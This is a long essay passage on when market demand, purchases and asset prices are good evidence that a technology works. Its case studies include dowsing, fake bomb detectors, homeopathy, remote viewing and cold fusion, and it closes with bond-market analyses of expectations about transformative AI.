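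He illustrates inexploitability with a housing boom in which 20,000 over-optimistic buyers compete for 10,000 houses. Many investors can see that prices will fall, but they have no practical way to bet against a particular house, so their doubts do not lower its price. If a house were too cheap, any of them could buy it. The market can therefore offer no easy profits even though its prices are badly wrong.

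Yudkowsky argues that people may be seeking something other than money. A medical study needs a researcher to run it and a funder to pay for it. If researchers want citations and funders want prestige, a cheap treatment that offers neither may go untested. A researcher or funder who cares only about patients may not find the other party the study needs.

He groups the causes of such failures under three headings:

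- **The people who decide do not benefit.** An official who blocks a good treatment may lose nothing by it.
- **The people who decide cannot get reliable information.** The seller of a sound used car cannot easily prove that it is sound, because the seller of a bad one would make the same claims.
- **Nobody can improve things by acting alone.** Buyers use the classified-advertising site Craigslist because sellers do, and sellers use it because buyers do, so a better site may attract neither. Economists call this kind of stalemate a bad Nash equilibrium.

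Yudkowsky's main medical example is the intravenous food that hospitals give to babies who cannot digest milk. For decades the fat in the American version came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver damage. In one comparison of babies who already had it, 4 of the 42 who received fish oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of the 49 who received soybean oil. The soybean group came from earlier records, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. European hospitals could already buy a fish-oil product, but American doctors needed special permission to use it until regulators approved it in 2018.

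### The 130 light bulbs

Some people become depressed every winter, a condition called seasonal affective disorder. The standard treatment is to sit for 30 minutes in front of a very bright lamp called a light box, and about half of patients respond. Yudkowsky suggested that some of those who don't might respond to far more light. He had strung about 130 LED bulbs around a two-bedroom flat for his partner, and they seemed to help.

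Many people would dismiss this suggestion because "surely" some researcher has already tried it. The market-demand test leads to the same conclusion. By Yudkowsky's figures, about 3% of Americans, or nine million people, have severe winter depression that a light box does not relieve. Treating them at $1,000 each would bring in $9 billion, so by that test, a company should already be selling the bulbs as a treatment if they worked.

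Somebody would first have to pay for a trial. Anyone can buy LED bulbs, so a company that proved they worked would help sell its competitors' bulbs as well as its own. A university researcher would not need to sell anything, but would have to persuade a funder that using more light was an interesting idea.

Researchers eventually ran a trial, which Sandkühler and colleagues reported in 2022. They randomly assigned 62 patients either to spend at least six hours a day in a very bright room at home or to use a standard light box for half an hour. After four weeks, both groups had improved considerably and by similar amounts. Patients with brighter rooms seemed to improve more, but this was only an exploratory finding. The trial was not designed to test Yudkowsky's suggestion about patients whom the light box had not helped.

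People who assumed in 2017 that somebody had already run such a trial were probably wrong. But this trial does not support anyone who took the lack of an earlier one as a sign that the bulbs would beat the light box.

Almost any missing product fits at least one of Yudkowsky's three causes, so people can also use them to excuse products that don't work. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine can complain that physicists care only about prestige, that investors can't tell him from a fraud, and that no professor dares to be the first to support him. Such an explanation is more believable if it also predicts something we can check. Budish and colleagues' explanation, for example, implied that blood cancers would be an exception.

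The obstacle should also affect everyone who could have supplied the technology. Health services, insurers and charities in dozens of countries have different incentives, so a bad American rule cannot explain why nobody in Europe sells a product. The fish-oil feed passes this test because Europeans did sell it. An inventor whose machine has interested nobody in any country needs to point to a much broader obstacle.

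### Creating a buyer

Vaccines for poor countries may lack a supplier because the people who need them have little money. Firms also have little bargaining power once they have built a factory, because they cannot get back the money they spent on it. The governments and charities that buy vaccines for the poor can then insist on a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose, and a firm that expects this will not build the factory.

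Donors can address both problems with an *advance market commitment*, a binding promise to help pay for a vaccine at an agreed price if somebody supplies it. The first large commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. An effective vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but hardly any children in the poorest countries received it. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion.

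Suppliers could charge at most $3.50 a dose for ten years, and the fund would add another $3.50 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year. Over ten years, each could receive up to $1.05 billion in ordinary payments and $225 million from the fund, an average of about $4.25 a dose.

The economist Michael Kremer, who helped develop the idea, reviewed the scheme in 2020 with Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. They reported that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines and that this had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would probably have received one anyway. Both companies were already developing their vaccines for rich countries, so the promise probably did more to expand production than to speed up research. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that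 the companies were still charging too much.

The vaccines worked the same way before and after the promise. Malawi had almost no buyers for them in 2005, but by the end of 2011 it had a national vaccination programme. The earlier lack of demand was evidence of the country's poverty and provided almost no evidence about the vaccine.

A promise to buy a technology also makes its continued absence stronger evidence that it is impossible. Suppose a scientifically possible vaccine has a 10% chance of reaching poor countries within ten years without such a promise and an 80% chance with one, while an impossible vaccine never arrives. Someone who began 50% sure that the vaccine was possible should still be 47% sure after ten years without it if nobody had promised to buy it, but only 17% sure if donors had.

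## Why people pay for technologies that do not work

A vaccine that works can go without buyers for years. Useless technologies can also find buyers, and the false-alarm rate, f, measures how often they do. For example, a bomb detector that does nothing can sell for $30,000. The rate depends mainly on how soon users discover that a product does not work and whether those users decide what to buy.

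### How soon the buyer finds out

Hansson argues that pseudotechnology is rare because users can usually see when a device does not work, as with a lamp that never lights. If each use has a probability q of revealing that the device is useless, the chance that a user still does not know after n uses is (1 − q)ⁿ. For the lamp, q is practically 1, so users find out the first time they try it.

Suppose that a bomb detector never reacts, and that one car in 10,000 carries a bomb. The detector is right about the other 9,999. If a guard checks 1,000 cars, there is a 90% chance that none of them has a bomb for the detector to miss.

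Hansson discusses several kinds of exception to his rule. Sellers of energy-balancing bracelets, healing magnets and ghost detectors promise effects so vague or irregular that buyers cannot say what would count as failure. Cryonics companies, which freeze dead people in the hope that someone will revive them, promise a result so far in the future that no customer can check it.

Anyone can check whether a perpetual motion machine works, so promoters who cannot pass it off as still under development may hide a power source inside it. Hansson thinks such swindles are fairly marginal because they are so easy to expose.

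Dowsers who look for pipes make a definite promise, as did the sellers of a notorious bomb detector, and both found buyers who had a lot to lose if the method failed. These cases count against his explanation, which suggests that a useless device should sell badly if its seller makes a definite promise.

### Dowsing for pipes and leaks

In 2017 Sally Le Page, a doctoral student in biology at Oxford, heard from her parents that a water company's technician had used two bent tent pegs to look for a pipe. She asked Britain's 12 regional water companies whether they used dowsing, and ten said they did, at least occasionally, according to WHYY's *U.K. water companies sometimes use dowsing rods to find pipes*. Many later said that individual technicians did it, that it was not company policy and that it cost nothing.

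Most water companies have since said that they stopped dowsing. In *You'll like this… not a lot, but you'll like it!*, Blakely (2023) reported that 15 had abandoned it, while engineers at Thames Water and Severn Trent still used it to find leaks. Severn Trent said that it did not issue the rods or consider them effective.

Both companies had good reason to want a method that works. Thames was losing about 650 million litres a day through leaks, a quarter of its supply, and Severn Trent was losing about 400 million. A technician who wrongly decides there is no pipe under a road may also let someone dig through a water main.

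Dowsers do badly in controlled trials. The German government funded the best-known trials, which took place in a barn near Munich in the 1980s. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Dowsing* describes how the experimenters, who believed in dowsing themselves, put a pipe of running water on a wagon that could move along a 10-metre line on the ground floor. Dowsers on the floor above tried to say where it was.

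A looser preliminary round eliminated 457 of the 500 dowsers. The remaining 43 took 843 tests, in which a computer chose the pipe's position and neither the dowser nor the researcher beside them knew where it was. Overall, their guesses looked random. Six dowsers did very well in one series of tests, but no better than chance in a later one.

The physicist Hans-Dieter Betz, who helped to run the trials, continued to defend the results. His critic J. T. Enright replied in *The Whole Truth* (1999) that he had never accepted the analysis or the conclusions. According to WHYY, a sceptical researcher found that even the successful dowsers would have done better by always choosing the middle of the line. On a 10-metre line, always choosing the middle gives an average error of 2.5 metres, compared with 3.3 metres for guessing at random.

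Technicians can still have honest reasons to trust their rods. A Thames spokesman told reporters that he had been sceptical until he saw a colleague use them, and that he had since found leaks. He probably had, but Thames technicians also use the rods to confirm what other equipment shows, and a person who expects a pipe can make the rods move without meaning to. The technician then digs, finds the pipe and partly credits the rods.

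People who hire dowsers to choose where to drill a well can make the same mistake. The US Geological Survey points out that in many areas it is hard to drill without finding water. If 90% of the spots in a valley would make a good well, someone who picks spots at random will succeed about nine times out of ten. A landowner can learn whether dowsing works only by comparing the dowser's success rate with the rate for random drilling.

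The Skeptic's Dictionary reports that in a 1949 experiment in Maine, 27 dowsers completely failed to estimate the depth or amount of water in a field with no surface clues. A geologist and an engineer successfully predicted the depth at 16 sites in the same field.

The water companies had a stake in the result but apparently never made such a comparison. They paid almost nothing for the rods, so no manager had to justify the expense. Their household customers also could not switch to another supplier. The fall in dowsing since 2017 is some evidence that firms eventually drop useless methods. But the fall followed much public ridicule, which also gave the companies a reason to say they had stopped.

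### The ADE 651 bomb detector

Governments have paid high prices for a technology that did not work. The ADE 651 was a plastic wand with a swivelling antenna that was supposed to point towards explosives. The British businessman James McCormick had modelled it on a device for finding golf balls, and the antenna was not connected to anything. He sold more than 7,000 of them to Iraq and other countries. Judge Hone (2013), in *R -v- James McCormick*, said that they cost less than $50 each to make and sold for between $2,500 and $30,000.

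One invoice showed sales to Iraq of more than $38 million, and McCormick admitted total sales of more than $50 million. The jury found that he knew the detectors did not work. Judge Hone gave him the maximum sentence of ten years, saying that the detectors had given people a false sense of security, which had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries.

Other companies sold similar devices. Tufts University's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam* lists 13 countries that bought them. According to Thai PBS World's *GT200*, Thai agencies bought 1,354 of a model called the GT200 for more than 1.13 billion baht, or about 835,000 baht each. Mexico bought more than 940, mostly for its army, and the state oil company Pemex had 54.

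A Mexican judge eventually ordered the army to take part in a scientific test of the GT200. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís ran the test in a disused ballroom in October 2011 and reported it in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (2013). A soldier hid more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets in one of eight cardboard boxes, and a second soldier searched for them with the GT200. In the first four trials, the second soldier watched the first hide them, and then found the right box all four times.

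The researchers then chose the box by tossing coins while the searcher was out of the room. Using the GT200, the searcher picked the right box in 3 of 20 attempts. Guessing would get 2.5 right on average, and at least 3 right in about 46% of such tests. A device that found the right box even half the time would get 3 or fewer right in only about one in 800 tests.

The soldiers seem to have been sincere. Before the test, one of them worried that medicines in neighbouring houses might interfere with the GT200, asked for a table of coffee and soft drinks to be removed, and thought the envelope holding the pills smelled of marijuana. After three searches, the operator said the device stops working when its user is tired. At a checkpoint, soldiers could use any of these excuses to explain away a failure. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís prevented this in the test by having the soldiers sign a statement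 beforehand that the conditions were suitable, and by letting the operator rest.

The success of these devices is a problem for Hansson's explanation, because anyone can test in a day, using eight boxes, whether an antenna points at explosives. But ordinary use of a detector rarely includes such a test. A guard who waves a wand at a car usually learns nothing about whether the wand works, because nearly all cars are harmless. If a bomb does get through, it may explode miles away, and nobody can say which checkpoint missed it.

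The people who could have arranged a test did not always want one. A former president of Mexico's Academy of Sciences had earlier offered to supervise a test, but the Mexican army refused, saying that the purchase contract did not allow it.

In Iraq, some officials apparently gained from the purchase itself. View from LL2's *R v McCormick* cites a report by the US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, which said that Iraq had spent $122 million on the detectors and that McCormick had paid as much as $92 million of that to officials in bribes. These sums are hard to reconcile with the much smaller sales figures in Hone's remarks. But if the proportion is roughly right, up to three-quarters of the price went to officials who would profit whether or not the wands found bombs, while the soldiers who depended on the wands at checkpoints had not chosen them.

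Demand for these devices continued after they were exposed. Skeptic's *Those Damn Magic Sticks* reports that an official at Sandia National Laboratories, which tests equipment for the US government, said no device of this type it had tested had ever beaten chance. The Intercept's *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (2015) describes how a reporter saw a guard still using an ADE 651 at Karachi airport the year after McCormick went to prison.

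### Homeopathy

Homeopaths treat an illness with a highly diluted substance that causes similar symptoms in healthy people. To make a common strength called 30C, manufacturers dilute the substance a hundredfold 30 times, or by a factor of 10⁶⁰ in all. A bathtub of water contains fewer than 10²⁹ molecules, so a pill of this strength almost certainly contains none of the original substance.

Americans spent about $2.9 billion on homeopathic medicines in 2007, according to a US government survey. Most colds clear up within a couple of weeks, and people tend to take a remedy when they feel worst, so they usually get better afterwards and never see how the same cold would have gone without the remedy.

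Clinical trials supply the missing comparison by giving some patients a dummy pill. In a 1997 paper in *The Lancet*, Klaus Linde and colleagues combined 89 such trials and found that patients given homeopathy did better than those given the dummy, but they did not find enough evidence that it worked for any particular condition.

In 2005 Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 homeopathy trials with 110 similar trials of conventional medicine. Small and poorly designed trials gave more favourable results for both. In the larger, better-designed trials, conventional medicine still had a clear benefit, while homeopathy's was small enough to be due to chance. Defenders of homeopathy objected that the result depended on which trials counted as large, since only eight homeopathy trials did. In 2015 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council completed a review of research on 61 conditions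 and found no reliable evidence that homeopathy was effective for any of them.

France's public health insurance paid part of the cost of homeopathic medicines for decades. It stopped only in 2021, after the national health authority judged that the evidence did not justify the payments. An insurer should be harder to fool than a patient with a cold, because it can compare thousands of people. But many French patients and doctors liked the pills, and a public insurer has to consider what voters want as well as what saves money. An insurer's payments are therefore good evidence that a treatment works only if the insurer bases them on results.

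### Remote viewing

US military and intelligence agencies spent about $20 million between the 1970s and 1995 on remote viewing, the supposed power to see distant places with the mind. The money funded laboratory experiments and attempts to describe real targets such as foreign military sites.

In 1995 the CIA commissioned an outside evaluation, for which the statistician Jessica Utts and the psychologist Ray Hyman reviewed the laboratory work and reached different conclusions. Utts concluded that psychic ability was well established by the usual standards of science, because people had consistently described hidden targets better than chance would predict.

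Hyman accepted that the most recent results were too strong to be a statistical fluke, but not that psychic ability explained them. An undetected flaw in the experiments could also have produced them. In particular, the project's own director had judged how well the descriptions matched the targets. Hyman wanted independent laboratories to get the same results before accepting psychic ability as the explanation. His position is the more reasonable one, because experiments often contain hidden flaws and there is no other good evidence that anyone can see at a distance.

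The evaluators could judge whether remote viewing was useful without settling this dispute. They found that the descriptions were often too vague or inaccurate to act on and that remote viewing had never guided an intelligence operation, and the government closed the programme.

Two decades of spending by a well-informed buyer is weak evidence that remote viewing worked. The total was $20 million, or about $1 million a year, a tiny amount for agencies that feared the Soviet Union might develop it first. Spending that much could have been sensible even if success was very unlikely.

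### Cold fusion and the E-Cat

In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They thought the cause was nuclear fusion, which normally requires temperatures like those inside the sun. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the effect, and most physicists dismissed it. In 2011 the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi claimed to have a reactor, the E-Cat, that used a similar process to produce commercially useful heat.

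Hansson groups cold fusion with perpetual motion, but the philosopher Huw Price (2022) takes cold fusion much more seriously in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*. He points out that atomic nuclei contain huge amounts of energy, and that physicists have no watertight argument against the possibility of releasing it at low temperatures. This makes cold fusion importantly different from perpetual motion, which would need energy from nowhere, but it does not show that anybody has found a way to release the energy.

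Price's main argument is that the world needs clean energy so badly that even a 5% chance of cold fusion working would justify serious research. He thinks scientists avoid the subject because studying it would damage their reputations, and that its poor reputation then keeps anyone from looking at new evidence.

He puts the chance above 5% partly because businesses have been interested. Tom Darden, an American industrialist, backed Rossi through the company Industrial Heat. In Japan, Mitsubishi Estate and the boiler manufacturer Miura bought shares in Clean Planet, a start-up that works on similar reactions. In 2021, Miura agreed to develop industrial boilers with Clean Planet.

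*Clean Planet's path and plans*, which Hayashi (2021) presented at a US government workshop, includes the company's own timeline. It lists a 100-watt device in 2018 and tests of 1-kilowatt prototypes in 2021. Price argued that such claims must be true, mistaken or dishonest. He thought dishonesty extremely unlikely and put the chance of a mistake below 20%, so he gave the claims at least an 80% chance of being true.

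Sceptics thought that Rossi and others like him had to be either frauds or deeply confused, and several bet against Price at long odds. The science writer Philip Ball wrote in *Nature* in 2019 that no convincing evidence for cold fusion had appeared since the original announcement. By then Google had spent $10 million on experiments at several universities, and the researchers had found no sign of cold fusion. They did not rule it out, because they had not managed to create the conditions its supporters consider necessary.

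Price's own argument implies that the business interest is weak evidence. If a 5% chance is enough to justify research when the possible benefit is enormous, it can also justify an investment. An investor who would make 50 times their money if the technology succeeded breaks even on average at a 2% chance of success. Darden said that he was not especially optimistic when he invested, but found the possible benefits compelling. His investment therefore suggests that he thought the chance was worth taking, and a chance far below 80% could have been enough for that.

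Rossi's dispute with Industrial Heat is better evidence, because he said the company had agreed to pay $89 million if the reactor succeeded. A year-long test of a 1-megawatt plant ended in 2016, and the expert appointed to validate the test reported that the plant had produced many times more energy than it used. Industrial Heat did not believe the report and refused to pay. Rossi sued, then withdrew the case in 2017 as part of a settlement, so no jury decided who was right.

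Industrial Heat faced an $89 million bill, which gave it a motive to say that the test failed, but a working reactor would have been worth far more to the company, which had a licence to use it. In 2019, Price conceded that Rossi had not produced convincing evidence, and said there was evidence that Rossi had been dishonest with his backer.

Price remained hopeful about other companies, including Clean Planet. In 2021 the Japanese business press reported that Clean Planet's boiler would have a prototype in 2022 and go on sale in 2023. In April 2025 Tokyo's government gave the company a grant of 1 billion yen, about $6.7 million (Chowdhry 2025, *Clean Planet*). Early in 2026 the company announced another 500 million yen of investment in a press release, *クリーンプラネット、量子水素エネルギーの社会実装を本格加速*. In it, the company said it was at "the threshold of mass production" and described the investment as third-party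 validation, but named no customers.

Suppose Clean Planet had a 60% chance of having a customer it could name by early 2026 if its 2021 claims were true, and a 10% chance if they were false. The lack of one should then lower Price's 80% to 64% and a sceptic's 5% to about 2%, which is not enough to make them agree. But a customer would be much better evidence than another investor, because a factory could compare the boiler's heat with the electricity it used. Cold fusion's bad reputation is also a poor explanation for the lack of customers, since a factory that wants cheaper steam does not need physicists to approve of its boiler.

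### Which kinds of demand are good evidence

Buyers who benefit only when a technology works are harder to fool, but only if they can tell whether it works and act on what they learn.

| Who paid | Did they lose if it failed? | Would ordinary use reveal failure? | Did anyone check, and what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British water companies | Yes, but the rods cost almost nothing | Rarely, because technicians had other equipment too | No known comparison; most say they have stopped |
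| Iraqi officials who bought the ADE 651 | Not personally, and some reportedly took bribes | Almost never | They went on buying it without a proper test |
| Patients who bought homeopathic pills | Yes | Rarely, because most minor illnesses pass | Researchers did, but patients still buy them |
| US agencies that paid for remote viewing | Yes, but the cost was small | Sometimes | Yes, and the government closed the programme |
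| Industrial Heat | Yes | Yes, if it measured the heat properly | It rejected the test report and refused to pay |

These five cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often buyers are fooled. They do suggest that having a lot at stake does not by itself do much to protect people from useless technology. The soldiers who carried the ADE 651 had more at stake than any oil company, but they had no good way to discover that it was useless and no say in whether to buy it.

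Repeat purchases are most convincing as evidence that a technology works when buyers pay a substantial price, use the product themselves, would quickly see it fail and can easily buy something else. For example, factories' repeated purchases of a particular electric motor are good evidence that it works. If a product's effects are irregular, buyers also need to compare its results with chance or with the best alternative. An oil company could test dowsing by drilling some wells where dowsers suggest and others where geologists do, then comparing how often each group of wells strikes oil.

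Payments are most informative about whether a technology works when they depend on its passing a test that the seller cannot control. The US Army's contract with the Wright brothers set this condition.

Suppose a remedy has an 80% chance of selling well if it works and a 40% chance if it does not. Good sales would raise the estimated probability that it works from 50% to only 67%. Now suppose a working machine has a 50% chance of winning a contract that pays only after a fair test, and a useless one has a 2% chance. A single payment under that contract would raise the estimated probability that the machine works from 50% to 96%. That payment would be stronger evidence than the remedy's sales, even if the remedy had a million customers.

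## What investment and asset prices can say about a technology with no customers

Investment in a technology with no customers only loosely reflects what investors believe about it. A start-up's $1 billion valuation alone does not show whether investors see a 10% chance that it will be worth $10 billion or a 1% chance that it will be worth $100 billion.

The beliefs reflected in asset prices can be very accurate when somebody knows the relevant facts and can quickly profit from them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an example in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). After the US government announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of radioactive metals stayed flat. Armen Alchian, an economist at the research institute RAND, correctly inferred from these prices that the bombs used lithium. Nobody had published that fact, and RAND suppressed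 his paper.

Presumably some buyers knew or guessed what the bombs were made of, and they could profit from it within months. Prices are less reliable when nobody has such knowledge, or when those who do would have to wait decades to profit from it.

### How the prospect of AGI could raise interest rates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Nobody could buy it in January 2023, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued then that bond prices already implied a forecast of its arrival. The "EMH" in their paper's title stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect all public information.

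They wrote about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Their later academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines two versions. Aligned transformative AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year. Unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human values, causes human extinction.

They argue that expecting either version should raise the *real interest rate*, the interest rate minus expected inflation. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, and no reason if they expect to be dead. If everybody tries to save less and borrow more, the rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

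Suppose a household expects to spend 2% more next year than this year. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. On that assumption, a dollar next year is worth 1/1.02 of a dollar now. If the household also discounts next year by 1% because it is slightly impatient, it will lend a dollar only if it gets back at least 1.02 × 1.01, or about $1.03. The real interest rate is then about 3%.

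If the household expects to spend 30% more next year, it will want $1.30 × 1.01, or about $1.31, so the rate is 31%. Chow and colleagues use the same growth rates in their example. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance that everyone will die during the year, the household has a 95% chance of being alive to collect. It needs $1.03 ÷ 0.95, or about $1.08, so the rate is 8%.

When the numbers are small, this reasoning gives a simple formula:

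**real interest rate ≈ ρ + g/ψ + m**

- ρ is impatience, 1% in the example.
- g is the expected growth of spending.
- ψ is people's willingness to shift spending from one year to another, which is 1 in the example.
- m is the yearly risk of death.

The result depends a good deal on ψ. If ψ were 2, growth of 30% would bring the rate to about 16% instead of 31%.

Investors in 2023 could not know when, or whether, transformative AI would arrive, so Chow and colleagues also built a model in which it has some chance of arriving each year. They took their main estimates from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and assumed a 15% chance that the AI would be unaligned.

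| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's estimates) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the shortest forecasts for AI, and did not expect it as soon as Cotra did either.

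Real interest rates are much stronger evidence against the shortest forecasts of transformative AI than against a 10% chance of it by 2043. With no chance of transformative AI, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8%, which was already 1.2 points too high. That error is too large for the model to detect a 10% chance by 2043, which would add only half a point. The 30-year real rate also rose by two points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy were more likely causes than AI. But neither the model's error nor changes like these would easily hide the 13-point increase that the shortest forecasts imply.

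### The evidence for the link, and two possible conclusions

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds to check whether growth and interest rates move together. Payments on these bonds rise with prices, so their yields measure real rates directly, but the data cover only a few decades. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 years or more. The data points overlap in time and the four economies are connected, so there is less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

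The academic paper added surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries and a study of how real rates responded when new patents changed growth expectations. It again found that higher expected growth raised real rates. None of this evidence includes growth near 30% a year.

The link with extinction is harder to test, so the evidence comes from how individuals respond to a change in their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. An investor worried about AI has only an argument to go on, while these people had strong personal evidence about how long they would live.

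Chow and colleagues thought that either the market is right and transformative AI is probably decades away, or the market is wrong and somebody could make a lot of money by betting that interest rates will rise.

When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. Investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, and a rise of 3 percentage points would have cut their value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of this loss would have fallen on bonds maturing in more than 10 years, so Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake. They thought it unlikely that traders would overlook so much money. This is premise 2 of the market-demand test, applied to bond traders instead of oil companies.

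### Why traders might not correct the rate

A trader who believes that AGI is imminent may have little to gain from betting that interest rates will rise. If AI kills everyone, the winnings are worthless. If it produces ten years of 30% annual growth, people will be about 14 times richer, and an extra dollar will be worth about a fourteenth as much to them as it is now. The trader therefore needs rates to rise well before AGI arrives, which requires many other people to change their minds first.

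Chow and colleagues reply that the market would probably have time to react unless AI became dangerous almost overnight. They also point out that, even if the market never reacts, believers can borrow money and spend it now, for example on AI safety research. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay $5 on average.

Someone who expects AGI has a good reason to borrow, though the reason is weaker if money still matters afterwards, because they might still want to own more land than their neighbours. But a few thousand such people would hardly affect the world's interest rates. Many millions of savers would have to change their plans. The real interest rate may therefore reflect what ordinary savers expect more than what the best-informed investors know.

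Few traders may have tried to estimate the chance that AI will end the world. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, pointed out that most traders manage other people's money. Clients reward them for choosing investments that go up, not for working out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% and then advising clients to spend their savings. By 2026 bank strategists were publicly discussing AI's effect on bonds, but in terms of higher productivity, which is much easier to discuss with clients than extinction.

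A long bet is also costly to hold. To bet against a bond, a trader borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less, paying the owner interest in the meantime. Chow and colleagues mention a fund that bets the equivalent of three dollars against bonds for each dollar invested. By their method, a 3-point rise in interest rates would earn its investors 162%, but a 1-point fall would lose them 54%. An investor who was right about AI in 2040 could still run out of money in 2030. Chow and colleagues accept that the trade is risky, which makes it more plausible that the market could stay wrong.

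### Bond yields when new AI models come out

A more direct test is to see how bond yields change when there is news about AI. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured changes in the yields of US government bonds around AI model releases. The paper first covered releases from 2023 and 2024, and a July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

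Chow and colleagues argue that real yields should have risen if the news had made investors expect faster growth or extinction, but real yields fell. Ordinary bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed a similar pattern.

To test whether the changes in yields were due to chance, the two economists drew random sets of dates 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same. If releases had no effect, changes as large as those within 15 trading days of a release would appear about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. For 30 trading days, the figure was 13%. A different test, which allows for a company rushing out a model because a rival has released one, gave 8% and 15%. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that yields respond to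 AI news.

They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Forecasters moved their estimate of AGI's arrival earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the dates of 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the estimate moved earlier, so investors seem to have been reacting to progress in AI.

It is much less clear what the investors were thinking. In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release led investors to lower either their expectations of growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be a strange response to good news about AI, and economists have suggested several other explanations.

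The economist Caleb Maresca has published models with opposite results for interest rates. Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. In a newer model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The newer model allows for differences between households. If the gains go mostly to people who own shares, the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer and so save more, which lowers the rate.

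Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, explain the fall in yields through the government's budget. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, so the government is better able to repay its debts. Investors would accept a lower yield because the bonds would be safer. The paper estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more.

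This could explain why yields fell by a tenth of a point, but it could not cancel out the huge increase that Chow and colleagues would expect from 30% growth. Even a perfectly safe bond has to yield enough to persuade people not to spend the money now. Maresca's newer model is a more serious problem for their argument because it combines very fast growth with very low rates.

Whether the model is open or closed may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, and rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. If the two effects partly cancel, the overall level of interest rates may not reflect how strong investors' beliefs about AI are.

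### Real interest rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues wrote. The US 30-year real rate averaged 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). In August 2026 the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest since sales of these bonds resumed in 2010, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) puts the 10-year real rate at 2.91% on 2 December.

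AI is one of several possible causes of the rise in bond yields. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government was also borrowing about 6% of national income, and central banks had stopped buying bonds. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported that by 1 December traders had fully priced in a Federal Reserve interest rate increase the following week.

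Other analysts put more weight on growth. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reported a JPMorgan Private Bank strategist's suggestion that investors might be expecting AI to make the economy more productive. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, argued that yields were still low for an economy whose incomes and spending were growing about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation.

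The Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because of growth expectations, and considered inflation and government deficits more important (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that the year's rise in 10-year yields was mostly in real rates, which is hard to reconcile with ING's emphasis on inflation.

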